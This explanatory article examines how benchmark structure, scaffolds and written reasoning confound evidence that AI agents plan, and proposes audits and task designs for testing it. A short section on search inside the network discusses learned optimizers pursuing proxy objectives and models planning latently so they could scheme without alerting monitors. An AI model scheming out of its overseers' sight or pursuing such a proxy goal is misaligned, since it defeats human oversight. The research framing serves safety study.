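# Testing whether AI agents plan: how task structure, scaffolds and written reasoning confound the evidence

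## What planning means here, and which part of an agent might be doing it

Planning means choosing an action now by working out what it leads to several steps later. A chess player plans when she turns down a free pawn because taking it would lose her queen four moves later. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that act on a computer or in a simulated world, can now carry a task through hundreds of steps, and people often describe them as planning. A finished task is weak evidence of that, because the agent may have taken one sensible step after another without needing to look ahead. Biologists have the same problem with animals. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* points out that behaviour that fits planning can also come from trial-and-error learning or from simply repeating an earlier choice.

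### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network produces each token in a forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Each written token becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can build on its own intermediate results.

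A model on its own answers a prompt and stops. The scaffold is the software that lets it act. It sends the model a prompt, detects any tool request in the reply, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. It may also supply memory, retries or a plan. The environment is whatever the actions affect, such as a file system, a web shop or a game board. In a flight-booking agent, the model compares flights in its reasoning trace, the scaffold runs the searches and submits the form, and the airline's database is part of the environment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses this example to distinguish an agent's report that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the database contains a reservation.

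Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but notes that many products call everything outside the model a harness. The broad sense is more useful for a planning test, because a plan can enter through a prompt as easily as through the loop. Here, "scaffold" means everything outside the model, and "agent" means the model and scaffold together.

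### Planning, execution and looking ahead

Execution is carrying out steps that someone or something has already decided. A cook who follows a recipe is executing, while one who starts the rice before the fish so that both are ready at eight has planned. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, but it counts any decision about which steps to take and in what order as planning. Its example is a list of steps for choosing a flight: check times, baggage and reviews, apply discounts, then compare cost and travel time. A model could recite that list from memory, which would meet the paper's definition but not the stricter one, because the consequences of the steps played no part in choosing them.

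An agent can fail at making a plan or at carrying it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes agents that drift away from a structured plan and others that faithfully follow a plan ill-suited to the task. Drift is more likely on longer tasks, because an agent that gets each step right with probability p gets all t steps right with probability p^t if errors are independent. Failure on a long task therefore does not show that the agent planned badly.

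The main alternative to planning is a greedy policy, a rule that picks whichever action scores best at the current step without looking ahead. A driver who takes the road pointing most directly at the destination at every junction is following a greedy policy, which can fail if there is a river in the way and no bridge. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the rule as π(s) = argmax r(s, a), meaning that in situation s, the agent takes the action a with the highest immediate score r. They prove that for any such rule that prefers one action to another, there is an environment in which it gets no reward while the best policy gets an arbitrarily large one.

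Wang and colleagues also observed this in experiments where agents answered questions by walking through a graph of linked facts. Some first steps were traps that scored well but didn't lead to the answer. A greedy agent did as well as one that looked ahead when the researchers forced the correct first step, and every agent failed when they forced the trap. The researchers also class ordinary step-by-step written reasoning as a greedy policy, which seems hasty. That description fits the scoring rules in their experiments, but a model can also use its reasoning trace to follow a route to the end before it moves, which is not greedy.

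Lookahead depth is how far ahead a chooser must look to get the present choice right. It is easy to confuse with the number of steps in the task, but a task with many steps may need hardly any search. Climbing a thousand stairs, for example, takes a thousand steps but has a lookahead depth of one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured something close to lookahead depth in 155 environments from common benchmarks for reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. Episodes ran for 10 to 200 steps, yet in 104 of the environments an agent could act optimally by always taking the action with the best average result, assuming all later moves were random.

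However, the averages in that finding come from random play continued to the end of the episode, so the scores contain information about the future even though the agent does no search when it picks the highest-scoring action. Training can put similar information into a network. This produces a cached policy, a learned response to familiar situations that lets the agent act well without working out the consequences at the time.

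Tasks also differ in how much an agent loses by not looking ahead. A task is decomposable if its subgoals can be achieved one after another without an earlier choice spoiling a later one. A shopping list is decomposable, because buying milk does not prevent buying bread. Painting a floor is not, because a painter who starts at the door may have to cross wet paint to get out. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives a formal counterpart to this idea, called a serialization, which splits a problem into subproblems that a solver can take one by one on the way to the goal. Each subproblem may still need a little search, but the solver does not have to consider later subproblems while solving an earlier one. The paper measures difficulty by "width", roughly the number of facts that a simple search must track together. In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle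 about stacking blocks, clearing a single block has width 1 and putting one given block on another has width 2, while the width of the full puzzle has no limit.

### The courier task

A courier with a parcel and a full map stands before three corridors, each 20 moves long. The corridors bend but never fork. One leads to the depot and the other two are dead ends. A door locks behind the courier at the first move, so the courier can't go back and try another corridor. A sign points to the corridor that looks nearest to the depot, but that corridor is a dead end. Every run has a new map, with the corridors in a new order.

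The corridors differ only at their far ends, so the first choice has a lookahead depth of 20. The remaining 19 moves round the bends are just execution. The task is also not decomposable, since entering the wrong corridor spoils everything that follows. If the courier makes no mistakes on the way, the rule behind the first choice determines the number of deliveries.

| Rule for the first choice | Chance of the right corridor | Expected deliveries in 300 runs |
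|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 1 in 3 | 100 |
| Follow the sign (greedy policy) | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid the sign, pick one of the other two | 1 in 2 | 150 |
| Trace the corridors on the map (planning) | 1 | 300 |

The 150 may not reflect any planning. A courier who has learned from earlier runs that the sign misleads will beat chance without reading the map, and an evaluator who compares the result only with one in three will mistake it for partial planning.

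### Three claims that one score can be made to support

Suppose an agent delivers all 300 parcels. The most modest conclusion is that the system as a whole plans. To support it, an evaluator needs a task on which greedy and cached policies do badly and the agent scores well above them. The planning can happen anywhere in the system, which is fine for a firm that wants its parcels delivered. For example, the scaffold might contain a short route-finding program that reads the map and adds "take the left corridor" to the prompt, so that the language model only has to follow the directions.

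A model can get credit for decisions that its scaffold made. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Agents built on two frontier models, Claude and Kimi, each scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled the retries, paging, removal of duplicates and final submission, which were the decisions the benchmark was meant to test. The scorer also hid differences because it graded the form of the answer rather than its content. Zhang and colleagues propose that the scaffold must leave to the model every decision a benchmark claims to measure, a condition that applies directly to planning. If a benchmark fails this condition, the evaluator can return the decisions to the model or report the score as the whole system's.

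A stronger claim is that the model plans when it is allowed to write out its reasoning. To test this, the evaluator removes the route finder, gives the model only the map and the rules, and lets it produce a reasoning trace before it names a corridor. A high score can now be credited to the model, provided nothing in the prompt gives the answer away. Showing that the trace led to the choice takes separate evidence, because the model could choose a corridor first and write the reasons afterwards. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

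The most demanding claim is latent planning, which means that the weights, the network's learned parameters, plan within a forward pass, with no intermediate steps written down. To test it, the evaluator makes the model name the corridor at once. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) ran a task much like the courier task on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point and the model must name the first node on the branch that leads to a target. No local cue separates the branches, so accuracy above chance means that information has travelled along a branch inside the network. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of March 2026, beat chance up to a depth of seven steps with its written reasoning switched off. Models trained in the same study to write out the search solved graphs that needed twenty steps. A model could therefore do very well on the courier task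 with written reasoning and fail without it.

Behaviour alone doesn't show how a network arrives at its answer, so establishing latent planning also requires evidence from inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They studied a small network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the level unsolvable. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity where it would push each box. The researchers observed these plans forming and changing, and when they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the channels that store the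 routes in a network of the same design. Wiping the memory of 37 of these channels cut the solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 channels of other kinds.

For language models the evidence is thinner, and much of it concerns planning a word rather than an action. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". Suppressing the features for the planned word in the Qwen-3 models made "an" less likely. This is causal evidence, but it covers planning across one word, far less than a corridor of 20 moves.

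Reading the future word out of the network would not have been enough to show planning, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable and doesn't plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that in every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion, information compatible with a plan was present at the line break, but what the models wrote next depended on the last word instead.

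### Why search inside the network matters

A delivered parcel looks the same whichever part of the agent chose the corridor, but the difference matters a great deal to some safety researchers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. Useful behaviour doesn't make something an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. They worry that a network that does its own search may also have its own objective. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent may learn to look for red things instead of doors, and in a maze with blue doors it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

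Whether training on long tasks builds such a search is an open question, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when it might. Training has a budget P of optimization for N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building an internal search of power x uses f(x) of the budget, and the rest goes into ready-made responses. Each situation then benefits by (P − f(x))/N + x, because the ready-made part is divided among all N situations while the search applies in full to each. More search therefore helps as long as adding one unit of it uses less than N units of the budget. In this model, variety favours search but length alone does not, so a long training task that a greedy policy can solve would give little reason to expect search in the weights.

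Language models can also plan in writing. Xu and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning usually lets a model write out its reasoning, so training may produce search that happens mostly in text that people can read. Search within the weights is harder to observe. Hanna and Ameisen say they study it because a model that plans without writing could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output.

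### What gets in the way

Three confounds make it hard to tell which, if any, of these claims an ordinary benchmark score supports. Many tasks can be solved one good step at a time, so an agent can succeed without planning. The scaffold often supplies the plan, and the model is wrongly credited with it. Written reasoning moves deliberation out of the weights and into text, so success with a reasoning trace doesn't measure what the network can work out in a forward pass.

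## Check whether the task can be solved without planning

An evaluator can check whether a task needs planning before using it to test an agent. The evaluator first runs three agents that cannot plan on the task: one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that is greedy. The evaluator then asks whether the subgoals can be achieved in any order, whether any move is irreversible, and whether the scorer accepts any valid solution or only a short one. These checks concern what Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. They found violations in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed.

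### Run three agents that cannot plan

The do-nothing agent returns an empty reply and changes nothing. It should score zero, as it would in the courier task, where a courier who never moves delivers no parcels. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The benchmark deliberately includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and its scorer checks the final state of the database. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes too. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the do-nothing agent. Some other tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text, so an agent that changes nothing but prints the whole database would pass 40% of the airline tasks and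 9.6% of the retail tasks.

With a floor this high, other scores are hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 (54%), but up to 19 of those may be tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, so the model solved between 8 and 27 of the 31 tasks that required action. GPT-5 passed only 15 tasks and GPT-4.1 only 8, so they failed at least 4 and 11, respectively, of the 19 tasks they could have passed by doing nothing.

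The maintainers have since repaired much of τ-bench, but a do-nothing agent may still pass some tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. The reasons for exclusion include wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and dates in the past, but not that a do-nothing agent passes. The developers released a corrected version, τ³-bench, in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Their notes in *tau2 bench* list more than 75 similar task fixes. A correct refusal still leaves the database unchanged, so anyone using the new version should run the do-nothing agent again. A better scorer would also check that the agent looked up the fare rules and told the customer why it was refusing.

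A random agent shows how much of a score could be luck. In 300 runs of the courier task, guessing would normally produce between 84 and 116 deliveries. In *The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents follow clues through Wikipedia to a one-digit answer, so a guess is right 10% of the time. An agent can score below that if it doesn't always answer. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.1% because it ran out of time and wrote an answer in only 5% of trials.

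The random agent needs the same scorer and the same number of moves as the agents under test. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from behavioural experiments, ran each task ten times with a script that pressed random valid keys, then tightened, replaced or dropped four scoring criteria that the script had passed too easily. The script's mean composite score on the revised benchmark was still 31.31, so a score of 35 is only slightly better than random key presses. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), none of the four small language models tested beat a random walk on mazes of 5 by 4 cells or larger.

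To build a greedy agent, the evaluator needs a rule that scores each action using only what is visible at the current step. A courier who always took the corridor with the shortest remaining route to the depot would deliver all 300 parcels, but whoever worked out those routes would have done the planning. Several greedy rules are worth trying, because one may succeed where another fails.

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000 and picking contracts from a market. The greedy baseline accepts the best-paid contract each turn, puts every employee on it and advances the clock. To trap agents that follow this rule, the designers made about a third of the clients offer attractive pay and then inflate the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

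Seven of the twelve models tested finished with less money than they started with. However, an agent can beat this baseline without planning, by refusing new contracts from a client whose contracts keep failing. A greedy rule that also blacklists such clients would be a fairer comparison. Making a profit is even weaker evidence of planning. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn, assigned all eight employees to each contract, and failed all 12 contracts it accepted from dishonest clients, but it still finished with $394,000 on average.

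### List the subgoals and try another order

Next, the evaluator lists the subgoals on paper, draws an arrow from each one to any other that needs its result, and checks whether achieving one can interfere with another. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) contains graphs of this kind for HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia passages. Some questions need two searches in a fixed order, such as one for a film's director and then one for the director's birthplace. Others need two independent searches and a comparison, such as which of two films is older. In both cases the first search doesn't interfere with the second, so the questions are decomposable.

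If subgoals share a budget, checking them in pairs can miss conflicts. An agent with $100 can buy any two of three $40 items, but not all three.

Kim and colleagues drew dependency graphs for six tool-use benchmarks, mostly from the benchmarks' own reference solutions. They found that 55 to 100% of the tasks were simple chains, in which each step depends on the one before, and that solutions averaged roughly 2 to 5 steps.

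| Benchmark | Average steps | Share of simple chains |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 1.9 | 100% |
| ToolHop | 2.9 | 100% |
| GAIA | about 5 | 100% (assumed) |
| TaskBench | 1.7 | 94% |
| T-Eval | 4.8 | 62% |
| NESTFUL | 3.4 | 55% |

The GAIA figure is weaker than the rest because GAIA has no structured reference solutions. Kim and colleagues instead used the step counts that annotators reported for 165 tasks and treated each task as a chain.

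Such short solutions leave little to look ahead to, but a chain can still be hard. The courier's correct route is also a simple chain, yet the right first move depends on what lies 20 moves away. The choice is hard because of the corridors the courier should not take, and a reference solution leaves those out. Branching tasks may need no planning. In a typical branch of the Amazing Agent Race, the agent finds the elevation of a place and the number of attractions nearby, then combines the two numbers. It can look them up in either order.

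Kim and colleagues built a new benchmark instead of repairing the six. It has 1,400 tasks, 600 of which branch, but it also has a shortcut. Its clues reveal enough for agents to work out some of the tool calls without finding the right pages. In 14 to 21% of trials on the branching tasks, the agent got the right answer after visiting fewer than 30% of the pages it was supposed to need. Without those trials, accuracy drops from 31% to between 14 and 17%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

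### Look for moves that cannot be undone

If an agent can undo any wrong move without penalty, it can solve the task by trial and error. The evaluator should therefore mark the irreversible actions, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or going through a door that locks. A step limit also penalizes mistakes. The Amazing Agent Race allows one and a half times as many steps as a task has stops, with a minimum of ten, so an agent with 22 stops has 33 steps and can waste 11.

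*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on tasks of both kinds. In one, trucks drove between cities on one-way roads, so a wrong turn could put the destination out of reach. A three-layer network succeeded every time with 10 cities, but only 30% of the time with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose number of layers grew with the map always succeeded. In Blocksworld, where an agent can reverse any move, a three-layer network succeeded every time even with 50 blocks, though its plans were longer than necessary.

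A final move doesn't always require planning, because the right choice may be obvious. If the sign in the courier task were accurate, a greedy courier would deliver every parcel despite the locked door.

### Why so many planning domains are easy

Researchers in automated planning use a problem's width to partly explain why simple methods solve so many of their test problems. For a problem of width 2, a simple search works outward from the start and drops any situation that contains no new pair of facts. With 100 facts, it explores at most 100², or 10,000, situations out of up to 2^100 possible ones.

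Bonet and Geffner (2020), in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width*, cite a test of this search on 37,921 problems from planning competitions held up to 2012. The search solved more than 88% of them, including every problem in 26 of the 37 domains. Each problem had a single goal because the researchers had split problems with several goals into separate ones. The result shows that most of these goals are easy to reach one at a time, but not whether they interfere with one another.

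Serialization deals with the combined problem by putting subgoals in a workable order. In their later paper, Bonet and Geffner work through a delivery domain in which an agent on a grid carries packages to a target cell, one at a time. The width is 2 with one package but has no limit with many, because a search for the shortest plan has to keep track of all the packages already delivered. Simple rules bring it down:

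- A rule to reduce the number of undelivered packages splits the task into single deliveries, and the width falls to 2.
- A second rule, to pick up a package first, splits each delivery in half, and the width falls to 1.
- Two more rules, to approach the nearest package when empty-handed and the target when carrying one, bring the width to 0.

At width 0, every subproblem takes one step, so the rules form a complete policy and the agent doesn't need to search. This doesn't hold if following the subgoals can lead the agent into a dead end, in which case Bonet and Geffner count the width as infinite.

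A policy like this can get an agent through a very long task. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Bonet and Geffner describe a rule that works for any odd number of disks. The player moves the smallest disk one peg to the left, or to the last peg if it is on the first, then makes the only legal move with another disk, and keeps alternating between the two. Nine disks take 511 moves, and the player never has to look ahead.

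Mao and colleagues applied similar ideas to neural networks, asking how large a network must be to go straight from the current situation and a goal to the next action. Their version of width counts the conditions that a solver must keep true while it works on the next subgoal. It is 1 for Blocksworld and 0 for Logistics, a domain about moving packages between cities, however many blocks or cities there are. Each domain therefore has a compact reactive policy. The network only has to relate a few objects at a time, although it may need more layers for taller towers or longer routes. PlanBench, a test of planning in language models, uses both domains, as He and colleagues note.

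Sokoban is different because its boxes share limited free space, so a solver may have to choose each box's position with later pushes in mind. Mao and colleagues found no constant width for it and think a network of fixed size probably can't solve it in general. This is compatible with the small Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied, since a network can learn to solve many levels without being able to solve levels of every size.

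These results about networks cover goals with a single condition, such as having nothing on top of block A. An agent can often still achieve several conditions one at a time, but this usually doesn't guarantee the shortest plan. Whether a task needs planning can therefore depend on whether the scorer accepts any plan that works or only the shortest.

### Ask whether any solution counts or only a short one

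In Blocksworld, n blocks stand in towers on a table. A move takes a block that has nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another clear block. The goal is a particular arrangement of towers. An agent can always reach it by putting every block on the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, so the plan has at most 2n moves. The agent has to remember whether it is taking down or building, but it never has to predict what a move will lead to.

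Suppose there are five blocks in two stacks. A is on B, and C is on E, which is on D. The goal is to have E on C, which is on B, and A on D. The method above puts A, C and E on the table and then moves each into place, which takes six moves. The shortest plan takes four: A to the table, C onto B, E onto C, and A onto D.

A better reactive rule puts a block in its final place whenever it can, and otherwise moves a misplaced block from the top of a tower to the table. At the start no block can go to its final place, because A belongs on D, which is under C and E, while C belongs on B, which is under A. The rule therefore has to move either A or C to the table, and it ranks the two moves equally because neither puts a block in its final place. Moving A first lets C go onto B at the next move and gives a four-move plan, while moving C first leads to a five-move plan. The first choice therefore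 has a lookahead depth of two.

| Method | Moves | Passes if any valid plan counts | Passes if only the shortest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything down, then build | 6 | Always | Never |
| Better reactive rule, picking A or C at random | 4 or 5 | Always | Half the time |
| Look two moves ahead | 4 | Always | Always |

With five copies of the puzzle side by side, the reactive rule must guess right five times, so it finds the shortest plan in 1 of 32 attempts. An agent that looks two moves ahead still finds it every time. Harder arrangements need more lookahead. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every arrangement. Looking a fixed number of moves ahead would be such a method if it were always enough.

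Plan length also distinguished two networks that Mao and colleagues trained on Blocksworld. The task was to clear one block, and both the three-layer network and the one that grew with the number of blocks succeeded every time. With 50 blocks, the three-layer network averaged 15.7 steps and the other averaged 3.5, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

An evaluator who wants short plans has to say so in the instructions, because an agent that only needs a valid plan has no reason to look for a shorter one. The scorer should accept every plan of the shortest length, not just the one in the answer key. It can also report the ratio of a plan's length to the shortest length, which is 1.5 for the six-move plan above. This ratio is more informative than pass or fail, because an agent that finds a five-move plan has done better than one that takes everything down.

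### What the audit cannot show

The audit checks whether a task requires planning, but an agent may plan even when it doesn't have to. A chess player can calculate ten moves ahead and then make the obvious recapture. Likewise, a model that puts all the blocks on the table may have compared several plans and chosen the one that was hardest to get wrong. If a greedy rule can solve a task, success on it is poor evidence that the agent planned, but it isn't evidence that the agent didn't.

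An evaluator can remove the tasks that the simple agents pass and score the agent again on the rest. Removing the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes would leave 31 of the 50 in the original τ-bench airline set, before any correction for the other faults. The remaining tasks may still not need planning, because an agent may have learned a habit that works on them, as the courier did with the sign, or its scaffold may supply the plan. These tasks are more useful if the designer also knows why the greedy rule fails on them. The easiest way to ensure this is to build a task in which the move that looks best at the start is wrong.

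## Build tasks in which the first choice depends on later consequences

An agent that doesn't look ahead does worse on a good planning task. Six design rules help ensure this, and the courier task can illustrate all of them.

### Six design rules

The task needs a misleading local cue, such as the sign in the courier task, or a greedy agent may choose correctly by luck. If the sign always misleads, a courier can beat guessing just by avoiding it. The evaluator can prevent this by making the sign correct in a random third of the runs. Following the sign, avoiding it and guessing then each yield 100 deliveries. The evaluator should report the 200 runs with a misleading sign separately, because a courier who follows the sign fails all of them and one who traces the corridors succeeds in all of them.

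A wrong choice must be impossible to undo, or at least take many moves to undo. If the courier could walk back, it would always find the depot by trying each corridor in turn. The locked door prevents that, and so would a limit of 59 moves, because going down a wrong corridor, returning and taking the right one takes 60.

Subgoals should interfere with one another, so that the agent can't deal with them separately. Suppose the courier has two parcels for different depots, must deliver parcel A first, and can use each corridor only once. Parcel A can go by the left or the middle corridor, but parcel B can only go by the left. The left corridor is shorter for A, so a courier who considers one parcel at a time uses the left corridor for A and then can't deliver B.

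The agent should have all the relevant information before it chooses. Otherwise, it may fail because it didn't know something rather than because it didn't think ahead. For example, if a map left out the dead ends, even a perfect planner would have to guess which route to take.

The agent also shouldn't be able to choose correctly from memory. A new map for every run stops it from remembering the right corridor, and made-up words for "corridor" and "depot" make the puzzle harder to recognize. Adding a new rule is a stronger safeguard. For example, if parcels can't cross blue tiles, a method memorized from ordinary mazes may lead to the wrong corridor.

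Finally, the evaluator should be able to change the lookahead depth without changing the length of the task. In the original courier task both are 20, so a longer corridor makes both the choice and the walk harder. The evaluator can instead put a wall across each wrong corridor at a chosen move and continue drawing the corridor beyond it. The position of the wall then sets the lookahead depth, and the length of the corridor sets the number of moves.

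Consider a courier who looks at most five moves ahead, follows the sign when the corridors look equally good, and gets each later move right 99% of the time. If the sign always misleads and one wrong move ends the run, the expected results are:

| Position of the wall | Corridor length | Expected deliveries in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Move 5 | 20 | 248 |
| Move 5 | 40 | 203 |
| Move 20 | 20 | 0 |
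| Move 20 | 40 | 0 |

This courier misses 45 more deliveries when the length is doubled, because it makes mistakes on the way. It misses every delivery when the wall is placed at move 20, because it can no longer see which corridor is open.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

The graph experiment by Wang and colleagues is a detailed example of a test built around misleading first steps. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a film, its director and the director's birthplace. The agent started from something named in the question and followed one link at a time towards the answer. The researchers gave it a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They kept the rest of the agent the same and compared four ways of choosing a step:

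- The greedy agent took the step with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
- The lookahead agent followed each option for two steps and chose the one with the highest total.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulated 16 routes up to three steps long and had a language model score each route as a whole. It used those scores to choose one step, then repeated the process.

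The researchers also labeled some possible first steps "myopic traps". A trap had to rank near the top on immediate score but put the answer out of reach or make the route to it much longer. Every question with a trap also had a first step that led to the answer. The researchers identified traps from the graph alone, so the definition did not depend on which mistakes a particular model made.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Average accuracy on three question sets |
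|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

Beam search chose more traps than the greedy agent because it also ranks routes by summing immediate scores. The trap rates probably cover only some of the questions. If beam search had chosen a trap on 71.9% of all questions and recovered from only 11.4% of its errors, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 36%.

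To test whether the first step caused the failures, the researchers forced the methods to start with either a correct step or a trap. The methods were equally accurate after a correct step, and all failed after a trap. Some of those failures were inevitable because some traps made the answer unreachable. The result with the correct first step is more informative, because it suggests that lookahead helped mainly with the opening choice. However, questions in the WebQSP set mostly need one or two steps, and those in the CWQ set typically need two to four, so little could go wrong after the first step.

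The experiment also breaks three of the design rules. Each question has a single goal, so there are no subgoals to interfere with one another. Longer routes require both more lookahead and more correct steps, so either or both could explain why accuracy falls on longer questions. The questions concern real facts, which a model may remember. Wang and colleagues list a baseline in which a language model answered without the graph and got 63.3% of WebQSP and 37.6% of CWQ right.

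### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues support the experiment with three propositions, each proved by constructing an environment in which a method fails or succeeds. For the greedy rule, they take any two actions that it scores differently and build an environment where the higher-scoring action leads to nothing and the other leads to a large reward one move later. In the courier task, the designer would check which corridor the sign favours and put the depot at the end of a different one.

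The second proposition extends the result to beam search. If the beam keeps B routes, the environment has B + 1 useless actions that each score 1 and a good action that scores 0. The beam fills up with useless actions and drops the good one at the first step. For example, a beam of eight fails when there are nine useless actions, and a wider beam fails in the same way if enough useless actions are added.

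In the third proposition, an agent that simulates one move beyond the immediate action finds the reward that the greedy rule misses. An appendix shows how to defeat deeper lookahead. If an agent looks k moves ahead, the designer can put each reward on move k + 1, so that the good and bad choices look identical to it. In a task of H moves, the agent then loses at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 moves and a lookahead of three, it misses at least five rewards. An evaluator can use this construction to set the delay before a reward separately from the length of the task.

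These worst-case results show that an environment exists in which the greedy rule fails, but not that such environments are common. Laidlaw and colleagues' benchmark study suggests that the rule does much better in many others. The proofs also don't assume that an action's score reflects its future reward. If the score equalled the total reward that the best continuation would bring, the greedy rule would be optimal, just as a chess player who could judge every position perfectly would never need to look further ahead. The propositions therefore concern greedy choice with a poor score, and an evaluator who reports that "the greedy agent failed" should say which score the agent used.

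The broader claim, that reasoning is not planning, depends on defining reasoning as greedy choice by a local score. Whether models reason that way is an empirical question. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) offers some evidence that they do, finding that shallow search best explained the moves models chose, even when their traces contained deeper search. One of Wang and colleagues' own results suggests otherwise. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning completed 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for FLARE, a difference of less than one task out of 200. The graph experiments used only Llama 3.1 and models of the GPT-4o generation, so they provide little evidence about newer models trained to reason at length.

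### Global constraints in DeepPlanning

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The main difficulty is that subgoals interfere with one another. In the travel tasks, the agent must produce an itinerary timed to the minute, with feasible journeys, that fits opening hours and a total budget. A longer museum visit may make the traveller miss a train. In the shopping tasks, a more expensive item can qualify the whole cart for a coupon and lower the total, so choosing the cheapest item in each category can be wrong.

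Qwen's *DeepPlanning* adjusts its databases so that each task has exactly one optimal solution. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, so pass rates are much lower than partial scores. On the travel tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting had an average partial score of 85.8% but got only 35.0% of itineraries completely right. Its pass rate across both domains, 44.6%, was the highest in the original results. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard on the *DeepPlanning* page with 58.9% overall and 61.5% on travel.

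Scores also vary greatly with the model and its scaffold. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports 12.4% for GPT-5.6-luna and 11.7% for DeepSeek-v4-flash, even with its method for organizing the evidence an agent collects.

A low score can have causes other than poor planning, because the agent has to look up flights, opening hours and prices before it can plan. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and counted 153 failures to fit the parts of a solution together and 107 violations of constraints the request didn't state, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. They also found failures to search for information. An evaluator could isolate the planning by putting all the necessary records in the prompt. Agents can also revise an itinerary or a cart before submitting it, which lets them correct a poor first choice.

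*HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) used DeepPlanning to test FLARE on newer models, all with written reasoning switched on. It compared FLARE with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use, and Reflexion, which revises its attempts after feedback but has no search tree.

| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
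| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 31.7% |

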